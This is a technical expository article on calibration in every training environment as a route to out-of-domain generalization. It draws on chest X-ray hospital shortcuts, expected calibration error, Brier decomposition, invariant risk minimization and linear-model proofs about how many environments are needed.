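# Calibration across training environments as an invariance principle for out-of-domain generalization

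## Environments, spurious features and calibration

Calibration across training environments is a criterion for choosing and training machine-learning classifiers that must work in places where nobody collected training data, a goal called out-of-domain (OOD) generalization. A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among patients given a 70% chance of illness, 70% are ill. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, wanted this match to hold separately in each training environment, such as a hospital, region or period. A 70% prediction then means the same thing in every training environment, a property called invariance, and the classifier has a better chance of working in a new environment.

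### Hospitals as environments

An environment, or domain, is a source of data or a set of conditions under which data is collected. Each environment has its own probability distribution over the inputs X and the label Y. In a standard example, the training environments are hospitals whose records the developer has. The test environments are hospitals where doctors will later use the classifier, and in the OOD setting the developer has no records from them.

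Wald and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts lung cancer from health records. Its inputs include smoking history, signs of disease in a chest X-ray, and marks that technicians put on the film. Hospitals differ in how many of their patients smoke, but the effect of smoking on cancer and the way the disease appears on film are the same at every hospital. Smoking history and signs of disease are therefore stable features, because their relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. The marks are a spurious feature, because their relation to the label changes. If one hospital marks only the films of bedridden patients, who tend to be sicker, and another marks every film, a mark is evidence of illness only at the first hospital. A spurious feature can therefore be an excellent predictor in the environment where the classifier was trained but stop being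 useful in another.

The example of the technicians' marks comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. Technicians had placed metal tokens in the corner of the image, often in a way particular to the site. A network trained to recognize the hospital correctly identified it for 99.95% of the films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It could do this without the tokens, since most regions of the image indicated the hospital.

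The hospital where an X-ray was taken was a strong predictor of pneumonia, which appeared in 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from NIH. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. Sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on films from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new films from the two combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. It reached 0.815 on films from Indiana University's hospital network, which had supplied no training data.

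Zech and colleagues then ran a controlled version, building training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates at both, the network scored 0.739 on new films from the training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% of patients ill at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. This is the most convincing part of the study, because it changed only how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. Indiana had 39 cases of pneumonia, so the external figures are rough (the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730).

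### Why ordinary training uses spurious features

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). The developer pools the data from all environments and picks the classifier f with the lowest average loss:

(1/N) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula does not include which hospital a patient came from, so ERM produces a model that uses the mark if doing so lowers the average loss.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example small enough to work out. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and X₂ an effect of it:

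- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

One training environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), which differ between environments. Pooling the two environments in equal parts yields weights of 1/16 and 15/16, so the prediction depends almost entirely on X₂, the effect of Y. ERM selects this pooled rule because its mean squared error is about 0.94, compared with 15 for the rule that uses X₁ alone. In a new environment where X₂ is set to a million regardless of Y, the pooled rule's predictions are off by more than 900,000, while the rule based on X₁ is as accurate as before.

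Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the shortcut inside the network by examining attention heads, the units in one family of image networks that set how much each part of the picture counts. They found a head that concentrated on text in the corner of the film rather than on the lungs in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. The pattern remained in 121 of the 123 affected images after further training of the whole network on X-rays. They give the same explanation as above, that the text correlates with how common the disease is at an institution, so the training loss never penalizes its use. However, switching the head off affected predictions for these images no more than for the others, and switching off two more heads did not change that. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the information in several places. The result is equally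 consistent with predictions that do not depend on the text at all, and the head behaved this way before the network had any training on X-rays. The experiment by Zech and colleagues is much better evidence that shortcuts do harm.

A classifier can still rank patients well at a new hospital even when a given score no longer means what it did at the old one. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained networks on NIH films and tested them on films from Stanford and Hanoi. For one network, the average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and it rose in Hanoi. The decision thresholds set at NIH worked much less well. At Stanford, the share of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) that this network flagged dropped from 0.424 to 0.008, although its AUC for edema was still above 0.82.

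### Calibration and its measurement

Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. Let f assign each input a number between 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The classifier f is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

E[Y | f(X) = p] = p

The left side is the fraction of patients with score p who are ill. The definition applies to groups, so a single patient's outcome cannot refute a prediction of 0.9. Weather forecasters used the idea long before machine learning existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 of 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, slightly more often than forecast.

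The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the score and the frequency. Few patients share exactly the same score, so in practice one sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of cases. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases and five bins:

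| Bin | Cases | Average prediction | Fraction positive | Gap | Cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 3.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to 5.62, and dividing by 30 gives an ECE of 0.187. More than half of it comes from seven cases whose predictions averaged 0.77, although only two of them were positive.

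Papers on neural networks often use a variant of ECE that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized. It compares the network's confidence in the class it picked with how often the pick was correct. Wald and colleagues use this variant with ten bins. The variants can give different values. For the 30 cases above, which come from a three-class problem, the confidence version gives 0.212. The number of bins also affects the result.

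*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out a further weakness of binning, which is that opposite errors within a bin can cancel. For example, if 66 of 100 patients with a score of 0.62 are ill, and 64 of 100 patients with a score of 0.68 are ill, every score is off by 0.04. If all 200 patients are in one bin, the average prediction and the frequency of illness are both 0.65, so the measured gap is zero.

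### Sharpness and the Brier score

Calibration alone does not make predictions useful. A program that outputs 0.342, the average rate at Mount Sinai, for every film from that hospital is perfectly calibrated there, with an ECE of zero, but doesn't help doctors. It lacks sharpness, the degree to which predictions separate cases instead of giving all of them the average rate. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) judged forecasts by how well they maximize sharpness subject to calibration.

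The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, contains both qualities. Group the cases by the prediction they received. Let group k have nₖ cases, prediction qₖ and observed frequency ȳₖ. Within the group, the average of (qₖ − y)² equals (qₖ − ȳₖ)² plus the variance of the outcomes, and for outcomes of 0 and 1 that variance is ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ). Summing over groups gives the decomposition that appears in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) and in the appendix of Wald and colleagues:

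Brier score = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(qₖ − ȳₖ)² + (1/N) Σₖ nₖ ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)

The left-hand sum is the calibration term and the right-hand sum is the refinement term. Lower values are better for both. The refinement term is small when each group is nearly all ill or nearly all healthy.

Suppose there are 100 patients. In one half 45 of 50 are ill, and in the other half 5 of 50 are.

| Predictions for the two halves | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
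|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Predicting 0.5 for every patient is as well calibrated as predicting 0.9 for one half and 0.1 for the other, but much less informative. Predicting 1 and 0 separates the two halves equally well but is overconfident. Relabelling 1 as 0.9 and 0 as 0.1 would correct this. No relabelling of the constant 0.5 can separate the halves, because every patient has the same score.

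For a calibrated classifier, the Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes minus the variance of the predictions, here 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, so more varied predictions give a lower loss. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) states more generally that, among calibrated forecasts, minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing sharpness.

### Calibrated on the pool, miscalibrated in each hospital

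All of these definitions refer to a single distribution. With several hospitals one has to decide which distribution that is, and pooling the records can hide a problem. Wald and colleagues use an example in which a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to patients at two hospitals. With 1,000 such patients at each, the figures are:

| | Patients with score 0.9 | Ill | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
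| Hospital A | 1,000 | 850 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Pooled | 2,000 | 1,800 | 0.90 | 0 |

The errors cancel just as they did inside a bin. Recalibrating on the pooled records would change nothing, since the classifier is already perfectly calibrated on them. The cancellation also depends on each hospital supplying the same number of patients. If hospital B supplied three quarters of them, the pooled frequency would be 0.925.

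Wald and colleagues take such a gap as a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on a spurious feature. The inputs that led it to output 0.9 are associated with different rates of illness at the two hospitals, as a technician's mark would be. The gap doesn't prove this, because patients at hospital B might simply be sicker in ways that no input records. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard error is about one percentage point per hospital. With only 40 patients at each, it would be nearly five points, and we could conclude little from the gap.

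Differences of this kind are common in medicine. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* (Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with data on 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. After the researchers merged the smallest hospitals, the share of malignant tumours ranged from 0.16 to 0.72, and calibration differed substantially between hospitals. They recommend plotting an average calibration curve with a prediction interval, a band meant to cover the curve of a new hospital. This method assumes that the new hospital is a random draw from the same population as the old ones.

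*Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, a small study of dialysis patients, suggests how poorly calibration on pooled data can carry over to a new centre. The model's calibration intercept on its pooled data was 0 by construction. When the researchers held out each of the four centres in turn and tested on it, the intercept ranged from −2.869 to 1.441, though some of that variation is noise because each centre had 70 to 100 patients.

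Suppose a developer closes the gaps in the table, so that 90% of patients who score 0.9 are ill at both hospital A and hospital B. If the patients at a third hospital were simply a mixture of those at A and B, 90% of those who score 0.9 would be ill there too. But a third hospital has its own technicians, and its marks may be related to illness in a way not seen at A or B. Under what conditions does calibration at the first two hospitals guarantee calibration at the third?

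## Why calibration in every environment is a form of invariance

The answer depends on how the third hospital can differ from the other two. If it could differ in every respect, data from A and B would be no guide to it. Wald and colleagues therefore assume that some parts of the process that generates the records are the same everywhere, and argue that calibration in each environment pushes a classifier towards relying on those parts.

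### The causal graph

Wald and colleagues state their assumption as a causal graph, a diagram of arrows between variables. An arrow from smoking to cancer, for example, means that changing how much people smoke may change how many have cancer. The graph contains the environment E, the label Y and three groups of inputs:

- causes of the label, such as smoking
- stable effects of the label, such as signs of disease on the film
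- spurious effects of the label, such as the technicians' marks

The arrows are:

- E → causes → Y
- Y → stable effects
- Y → spurious effects ← E

The developer doesn't need to know which inputs belong to which group.

The graph's two main assumptions are that there are no hidden variables and that no arrow runs directly from E to Y. The second means that the hospital affects illness only through the recorded causes. If the hospital also affected illness directly, patients with identical records could have any rate of illness at a new hospital, and the training data would contain no information about that rate.

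If both assumptions hold, Y is independent of E given both the causes and the stable effects. Once a doctor knows a patient's smoking history and the signs on the film, learning the hospital's name does not change the probability of cancer. This independence generally fails if the prediction also uses the marks.

The independence requires both groups of inputs. Suppose that signs of disease appear in 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without, at every hospital. If 20% of patients have cancer at a hospital with many smokers, two thirds of those with signs have cancer. At a hospital where 5% of patients have cancer, 30% of those with signs do. A classifier that uses the signs but not smoking therefore gives scores whose meaning changes between hospitals, even though it doesn't use any mark. The main text of Wald and colleagues states the independence for the stable effects alone,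 which is wrong when hospitals differ in smoking. Their appendix correctly includes both groups.

### Invariant predictors

Wald and colleagues call any quantity Φ(X) computed from the inputs a representation. It contains a spurious correlation if, among patients with the same Φ(X), the rate of illness still depends on the hospital. They apply this to a very simple representation, the classifier's own output f(X). A classifier f is invariant if, for every two training environments e and e′ and every score α that occurs in both,

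E[Y | f(X) = α, E = e] = E[Y | f(X) = α, E = e′]

Because Y is either 0 or 1, its average determines its distribution, so the equation means that Y is independent of E given f(X). (For continuous outcomes, two hospitals could have the same average but different spread, so the definition of calibration for regression also covers the average of Y².) Invariance requires the frequency of illness at score α to be the same at every hospital, and calibration in every environment also requires that frequency to equal α.

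A classifier that gives everyone the same score is not necessarily invariant. The same score would correspond to a higher rate of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where the disease was common, than at NIH, where it was rare. To be invariant across these two hospitals, a classifier has to use information that accounts for the difference in rates.

A classifier that is calibrated in every environment can still use the wrong information. Suppose a network recognizes the hospital perfectly and outputs that hospital's pneumonia rate, 0.342 for every film from Mount Sinai and 0.012 for every film from NIH. It is calibrated at both hospitals. It is also invariant, because no score occurs at both and there is nothing to compare. In the technical sense it contains no spurious correlation, yet it uses only features that identify the hospital and cannot distinguish between patients at the same one. Proving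 that a classifier ignores spurious features therefore requires further conditions on the classifier or the environments, beyond calibration in every training environment.

### Calibration and invariance differ by one relabelling

If f is calibrated in every training environment, both sides of the equation above equal α, so f is invariant.

Conversely, an invariant classifier may not be calibrated, but its scores can be corrected. Wald and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that for any invariant classifier f, there is a single function g such that g(f(X)) is calibrated in every training environment and has no greater squared error than f(X) in any of them.

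1. For each score α, pick a training environment e in which it occurs and let g(α) = E[Y | f(X) = α, E = e]. Because f is invariant, every choice of e gives the same value, so a single g serves all the environments.
2. In any environment, look at the patients whose new score is β. They may have had several different old scores, but the frequency of illness at each of those was β, so it is β for all of them together. The new classifier is calibrated.
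3. Among patients with old score α, the outcomes average g(α). The squared error in environment e therefore splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))² | E = e] = E[(Y − g(f(X)))² | E = e] + E[(g(f(X)) − f(X))² | E = e]

The last term is the average squared correction, which cannot be negative, so relabelling never increases the error. In the decomposition of the Brier score, the calibration term drops to zero and the refinement term does not change. If doctors then classify as ill everyone whose new score is above one half, they make no more mistakes than they would with any threshold on the old score.

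For example, suppose that a classifier gives only two scores and is overconfident in the same way at two hospitals:

| Hospital | Score | Patients | Ill | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.10 | 600 | 120 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 800 | 640 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |

The classifier is invariant, since each score corresponds to the same outcome frequency at both hospitals, but it is not calibrated at either. Replacing the score 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.10 with 0.20 calibrates it at both. The squared error falls from 0.175 to 0.160 at hospital A and from 0.180 to 0.160 at hospital B.

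Relabelling of this kind cannot repair the classifier from the previous section whose score of 0.9 corresponded to a frequency of 0.85 at one hospital and 0.95 at the other, because a single g would have to map 0.9 to both values. Yet that classifier looks better by the usual measure, ECE, which is 0.05 at each hospital, compared with 0.12 at A and 0.14 at B for the overconfident classifier. The average ECE over environments mixes differences between environments with errors that all environments share, which are harmless to invariance and easy to correct. A developer who wants to use ECE as a sign of invariance should therefore correct the shared errors first.

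### The connection to invariant risk minimization

IRM, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, arrives at the same condition from a different starting point. Let Φ turn the input into a representation, let w turn the representation into a prediction, and let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e. The full IRM problem is:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other function of Φ(X) has a lower loss than w

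The constraint requires that if each hospital fits its own best predictor to the representation, all of them can choose the same w. They generally cannot if the representation includes the technicians' marks.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write out a proof that this constraint is a statement about frequencies. Since w can be any function, each hospital can choose its prediction for one value z of the representation without regard to the others. Let m be the frequency of illness among its patients with Φ(X) = z. Under squared loss, the constant c that minimizes the average of (c − Y)² is the average of Y, which is m. Under cross-entropy, the average loss is

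−m log c − (1 − m) log(1 − c)

and setting its derivative to zero again gives c = m. One function w is therefore best at every hospital exactly when the frequencies agree for each z that occurs at more than one of them.

When the representation is f itself, this is the definition of an invariant classifier, and w is the function g of Lemma 1. Calibration in every environment is the special case where the best w leaves every score unchanged.

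The equivalence depends on the loss. If hospitals minimized absolute error instead, the best prediction for a group would be 1 whenever more than half of its patients were ill. Frequencies of 0.6 and 0.9 would then lead to the same w, so a representation that is not invariant would satisfy the constraint.

The full problem is hard to solve because checking the constraint for each Φ requires solving another minimization in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues instead used a penalty called IRMv1, which tests only whether multiplying the output by a constant would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues found that predictors can pass this test without being invariant. Calibration is a stricter test because it compares prediction and frequency at every score.

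Even so, the violation can be small. In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, ERM produces the rule (X₁ + 15X₂)/16, which fails badly when X₂ changes. When the rule predicts p, the average of Y is 0.985p in the environment with σ² = 10 and 1.008p in the one with σ² = 20. These errors cancel in the pooled data, where a regression of Y on the prediction has a slope of exactly 1. With 600 cases per environment, the difference between 0.985 and 1.008 is only about two standard errors, so a developer with small samples could easily miss it.

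### Earlier uses of the same condition

Researchers first looked for relations that hold in every environment as a way to find causes. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) observed that a causal model should predict as well after an intervention as before it, while other models may not. Their method collects all the models whose accuracy is the same across experimental settings. This collection contains the causal model with high probability, which yields confidence intervals for the causal effects. Arjovsky and colleagues trace the idea to 1940s econometrics research on the autonomy of causal mechanisms, meaning that one mechanism keeps working when someone alters another.

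Invariant causal prediction looks for a subset of the variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the number of subsets grows exponentially (20 variables have more than a million) and that single pixels are not plausible causes of anything. The method also fails on their regression example, because the noise in Y differs between environments and therefore so do the errors of the correct rule. IRM instead learns a representation and requires the average of Y given that representation to be the same in every environment. Wald and colleagues replace the representation with a single score, so a developer can test the condition with a calibration plot for each environment.

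Fairness researchers arrived at the same equation separately. Their groups are defined by attributes such as race or sex, and a score satisfies sufficiency if the outcome is independent of the group given the score. Once the score is known, the group adds no information about the outcome. Replacing "group" with "environment" gives the definition of an invariant classifier. Calibration within each group implies sufficiency by the argument above.

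Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) argue in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that ordinary training often satisfies sufficiency without special effort, though it does so while violating other fairness criteria. The best possible prediction from all the inputs, E[Y | X], is calibrated for every group that the inputs identify. A network that can identify the hospital from the film may therefore use that information to become calibrated at each training hospital, like the network that outputs 0.342 and 0.012. In fairness research this does little harm to calibration, because the people who later receive scores come from the same groups. But OOD generalization concerns hospitals that the network has never seen, and calibration achieved this way may not carry over to them.

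The opposite difficulty arises when the inputs contain too little information about the group. Benger and Ligett prove that full sufficiency may then be impossible. Suppose, for example, that the inputs have the same distribution at two hospitals but more patients are ill at one of them. Any classifier then has the same average score at both. A calibrated classifier's average score equals the rate of illness, so no classifier can be calibrated at both. The causal graph rules this case out, since the extra illness would have to come from a hidden variable or directly from the hospital.

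Arjovsky and colleagues mention in passing that one could treat groups of people as environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, made the connection explicit. They identified the IRM condition with sufficiency and described the frequency of the label at each score in an environment as that environment's calibration curve. Invariance then means that all environments have the same curve, and calibration in every environment also requires that curve to be the diagonal. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) proposed a single method for fairness and domain generalization, with guarantees that depend on sufficiently diverse training environments.

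Creager and colleagues used the condition to find environments in data that wasn't already divided into them. They trained an ordinary classifier, split the training examples into two sets so that examples with the same score had very different label frequencies in each set, and trained a new classifier with these sets as environments. On photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually matched the species, the new classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 18% higher than with ordinary training.

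Their analysis also shows that a developer cannot use just any split of the data as environments. The split that violates invariance most puts all positive cases in one set and all negative cases in the other. The frequency of positive cases at every score is then 1 in one set and 0 in the other, so no score that occurs in both sets can mean the same thing in each. Environments must differ through something other than the label itself, as hospitals do if the causal graph is right.

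### Mixtures of the training environments, and beyond

As noted earlier, calibration at hospitals A and B carries over to any mixture of their patients. To see why, give environment e the weight λₑ in the mixture, for example 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. Let Pₑ(α) be the share of patients in environment e with score α. In the mixture, the frequency of illness at score α is

Σₑ λₑ Pₑ(α) α / Σₑ λₑ Pₑ(α) = α

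This is an average of numbers that all equal α, so the weights make no difference.

Wald and colleagues state the result for linear combinations of the training distributions, which can include distributions that mixtures can't because some weights may be negative. Suppose that half of the patients are ill at every hospital, and that the presence or absence of a mark matches the patient's condition in 90% of cases at A and 80% at B, with everything else the same. At a third hospital, where it matches in only 10% of cases, the distribution is 8 times the one at B minus 7 times the one at A. The calculation above still works with these weights, so any classifier calibrated at A and B is also calibrated at the third hospital, even though the mark is usually wrong there.

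The guarantee is possible because the condition at A and B is demanding. A classifier based on the mark alone cannot meet it, because it would have to output 0.9 for marked patients at A and 0.8 for marked patients at B. Kamath and colleagues use the same linearity in a proof about two binary features.

Training for the worst case does not have this advantage. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, minimizing the largest error over the training environments amounts to minimizing some weighted average of their errors. In their regression example, the resulting rule works well for noise levels between those of the two training environments, whereas the invariant rule works at all noise levels.

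Calibration in the training environments guarantees nothing by itself about environments that are not combinations of them. Suppose technicians mark half of the films at hospital A and a quarter of those at hospital B. At both hospitals, 90% of marked patients and 10% of unmarked patients are ill, so the overall rates of illness are 50% at A and 30% at B. A classifier that outputs 0.9 for a marked film and 0.1 for an unmarked one is calibrated at both hospitals. It is also invariant, even though the hospitals differ in their rates of illness and in how often technicians mark films.

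At hospital C, technicians mark every film, and 30% of patients are ill, the same share as at hospital B. The classifier outputs 0.9 for every patient at C. No combination of A and B describes hospital C, because in every such combination 90% of patients with marked films are ill.

Disagreement between hospitals is therefore stronger evidence than agreement. If the same score goes with clearly different frequencies at two hospitals, a developer can tell that its meaning is unstable without data from a third. If the frequencies agree, the classifier may be using stable features, or the training hospitals may not differ in the way that would expose the spurious feature. Here, a third training hospital with C's marking practice would have exposed it. With many spurious features, a developer would need more hospitals, and they would have to differ from one another in enough ways.

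## Proofs for linear models: how many environments are enough

Wald and colleagues prove exactly how many training environments are enough in two settings, both with Gaussian (bell-shaped) inputs and a linear predictor. The inputs are stable and spurious effects of the label in the first setting, which is classification, and causes and spurious effects of the label in the second, which is regression. Both theorems assume unlimited data from each training environment and perfect calibration in all of them, and the required number of environments grows in proportion to the number of features.

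### From calibration to one equation per environment

In the classification model, the label y is 1 for ill and −1 for healthy, and the same fraction η of patients is ill in every environment. Given the label, the inputs in environment i are distributed as follows:

- stable features: x_ns ~ N(y μ_ns, Σ_ns)
- spurious features: x_sp ~ N(y μ_i, Σ_i)

N(a, B) is the Gaussian distribution with mean a and covariance B, and "ns" stands for non-spurious. The two groups of features are independent given the label. Only μ_i and Σ_i differ between environments. The classifier computes a score s = w_ns·x_ns + w_sp·x_sp, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability with an invertible function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

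Since the score is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, it is Gaussian too. Among patients with label y it has mean y·m_i and variance v_i, where

m_i = w_ns·μ_ns + w_sp·μ_i

v_i = w_nsᵀΣ_ns w_ns + w_spᵀΣ_i w_sp

Bayes' rule then gives the log odds of illness at score s:

log(η/(1 − η)) + [(s + m_i)² − (s − m_i)²] / (2v_i) = log(η/(1 − η)) + 2(m_i/v_i)s

If the classifier is calibrated in every environment, these odds must agree at every score. A Gaussian score can take any value in any environment, so the classifier cannot escape the comparison by using different scores at different hospitals, as the network that outputs 0.342 and 0.012 did. The ratio m_i/v_i must therefore equal a single number t:

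(w_ns·μ_ns + w_sp·μ_i) / (w_nsᵀΣ_ns w_ns + w_spᵀΣ_i w_sp) = t in every environment i

If t were zero, the score would contain no information about illness, and a calibrated classifier would have to give everyone the probability η. So t can be zero only if all the weights are zero.

The assumption that η is the same everywhere matters, since otherwise the term log(η/(1 − η)) would differ between environments whatever the weights.

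### An example with one spurious feature

Suppose that half of the patients are ill and that the stable feature has mean 1.5y and variance 1. A classifier that uses only this feature is 93% accurate in every environment. There is one spurious feature, with mean 3y and variance 2 in environment 1, and mean 2y and variance 1 in environment 2. Consider the classifier

f(x) = sigmoid(2(2x_ns + x_sp))

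with s = 2x_ns + x_sp:

| Environment | Spurious mean and variance | m | v | m/v | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 3y, 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 2 (training) | 2y, 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 98.7% |
| 3 (new) | −2y, 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 67.3% |

In both training environments, the true log odds at score s are 2s. The classifier outputs the same value, so it is perfectly calibrated in both, even though it uses the spurious feature. It is also much more accurate there than a classifier that uses only the stable feature, so a developer who picked the most accurate calibrated classifier would choose it.

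In environment 3 the spurious feature's correlation with illness is reversed, and the true log odds are only 0.4s. The model gives patients with s = 1 a 0.88 probability of being ill, but only about 60% of them are. With a stronger reversal, such as a spurious mean of −6y, the model's accuracy would be 9%, while the stable feature alone would still give 93%.

To find every classifier that could do this, multiply all the weights by t. This changes the common ratio to 1 and does not affect whether w_sp is zero. Rearranging then gives

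w_spᵀΣ_i w_sp − μ_i·w_sp = c, where c = w_ns·μ_ns − w_nsᵀΣ_ns w_ns

The number c depends only on the stable features, so it is the same in every environment. In the example, with w for the single spurious weight, the two training environments require

- 2w² − 3w = c
- w² − 2w = c

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w² − w = 0, so w is 0 or 1. The solution w = 1 is the classifier above. If the developer adds environment 3 to the training set, it contributes the equation w² + 2w = c. Subtracting the equation for environment 2 gives 4w = 0, so the spurious weight w must be zero.

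An arbitrary third training environment might not have helped. The classifier with w = 1, c = −1 is calibrated in every environment where the spurious mean (for y = 1) exceeds the variance by exactly one, such as those with mean 4y and variance 3, or mean 5y and variance 4. It could be perfectly calibrated in a hundred such environments and still get 67% accuracy in environment 3.

### Many spurious features

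With d_sp spurious features, the calculation is simplest when, given the label, the features are uncorrelated and all have the same variance σ_i² within an environment. The equation becomes

σ_i²‖w_sp‖² − μ_i·w_sp − c = 0

If we treat the squared length ‖w_sp‖² as a separate unknown, the equation is linear in d_sp + 2 unknowns. Its coefficients for environment i form the row (μ_i, σ_i², 1), up to sign. If d_sp + 2 environments have linearly independent rows, the only solution is zero. The rows of the three example environments, (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (−2, 1, 1), are independent. They would be dependent if the last row were (4, 3, 1), which is twice the first row minus the second.

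With arbitrary covariance matrices, Wald and colleagues need a stronger condition. They say that k environments are in general position if, for every non-zero vector x, the k vectors

(Σ_i x + μ_i, 1)

span all d_sp + 1 dimensions. Their Theorem 1 states that if more than 2d_sp training environments are in general position, every linear classifier calibrated in all of them has w_sp = 0. It is then calibrated in all other environments of the model as well.

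The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some non-zero w_sp satisfies the equations, and write them as

(Σ_i w_sp − μ_i)·w_sp − c = 0

So (w_sp, −c) is orthogonal to (Σ_i w_sp − μ_i, 1) for every i. By general position with x = −w_sp, these k vectors span the whole space (flipping the sign of the first d_sp coordinates does not change the dimension of the span). Only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, which contradicts w_sp ≠ 0.

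The number 2d_sp comes from counting the conditions under which general position fails. For a fixed vector x, the relevant kind of failure requires the k environments to satisfy k − d_sp separate conditions. Since x can vary in d_sp ways, it can typically be chosen to meet at most d_sp conditions. When k is greater than 2d_sp, more than d_sp conditions must hold, and Wald and colleagues prove that the covariance matrices that violate general position have measure zero, so matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution would violate it with probability zero.

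The factor of 2 is probably an artefact of the proof. General position rules out every vector orthogonal to the k vectors, but a calibrated classifier would need one particular vector to be orthogonal to them, built from the same w_sp that appears in the equations. This gives k equations in only d_sp + 1 unknowns, so d_sp + 2 typical environments should be enough here too. For ten spurious features, that would be 12 environments instead of 21.

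Both numbers are large for medical data. With 17 hospitals, as in the study of ovarian tumours, Theorem 1 would cover at most eight spurious features. A chest X-ray has thousands of pixels, and the developer does not know how many independent features in them vary between hospitals.

### Regression with causes of the label

The classification model contains no causes of the label, so it does not cover hospitals that differ in how many of their patients smoke. Wald and colleagues include causes in a regression model, where the label is a number. In environment i:

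- causes: x_c ~ N(a_i, A_i)
- label: y = β·x_c + noise with variance σ²
- spurious effects: x_sp = y μ_i + noise with covariance Σ_i

The coefficients β and the variance σ² are the same in every environment, and everything else may change. The predictor consists of w_c·x_c + w_sp·x_sp and a constant estimate of the variance, where x_c contains the d_c causes.

Theorem 2 states that a predictor calibrated in all k training environments must have w_c = β and w_sp = 0. It therefore has to use the causes with the right weights as well as ignore the spurious features. The theorem requires the average outcome β·a_i to be non-zero in every environment and to differ between at least two of them. One of the following must also hold:

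- k > d_c + d_sp + 1, and the matrix with rows (a_i, (β·a_i)μ_i, 1) has full rank
- k > max(d_c + 2, d_sp), the vectors μ_i span all d_sp dimensions, and a matrix built from β, σ² and the means and covariances of the causes has full rank

The main idea is visible with one cause, one spurious feature and β = 1. A calibrated predictor is right on average in every environment. At hospital i the average outcome is a_i and the average prediction is (w_c + w_sp μ_i)a_i. If a_i is not zero, then

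w_c + w_sp μ_i = 1

If μ_i is 1 at one hospital and 2 at another, the equations w_c + w_sp = 1 and w_c + 2w_sp = 1 have only one solution, w_sp = 0 and w_c = 1. Two hospitals are enough here. The theorem requires four, partly because its proof also covers predictors that are invariant but not calibrated.

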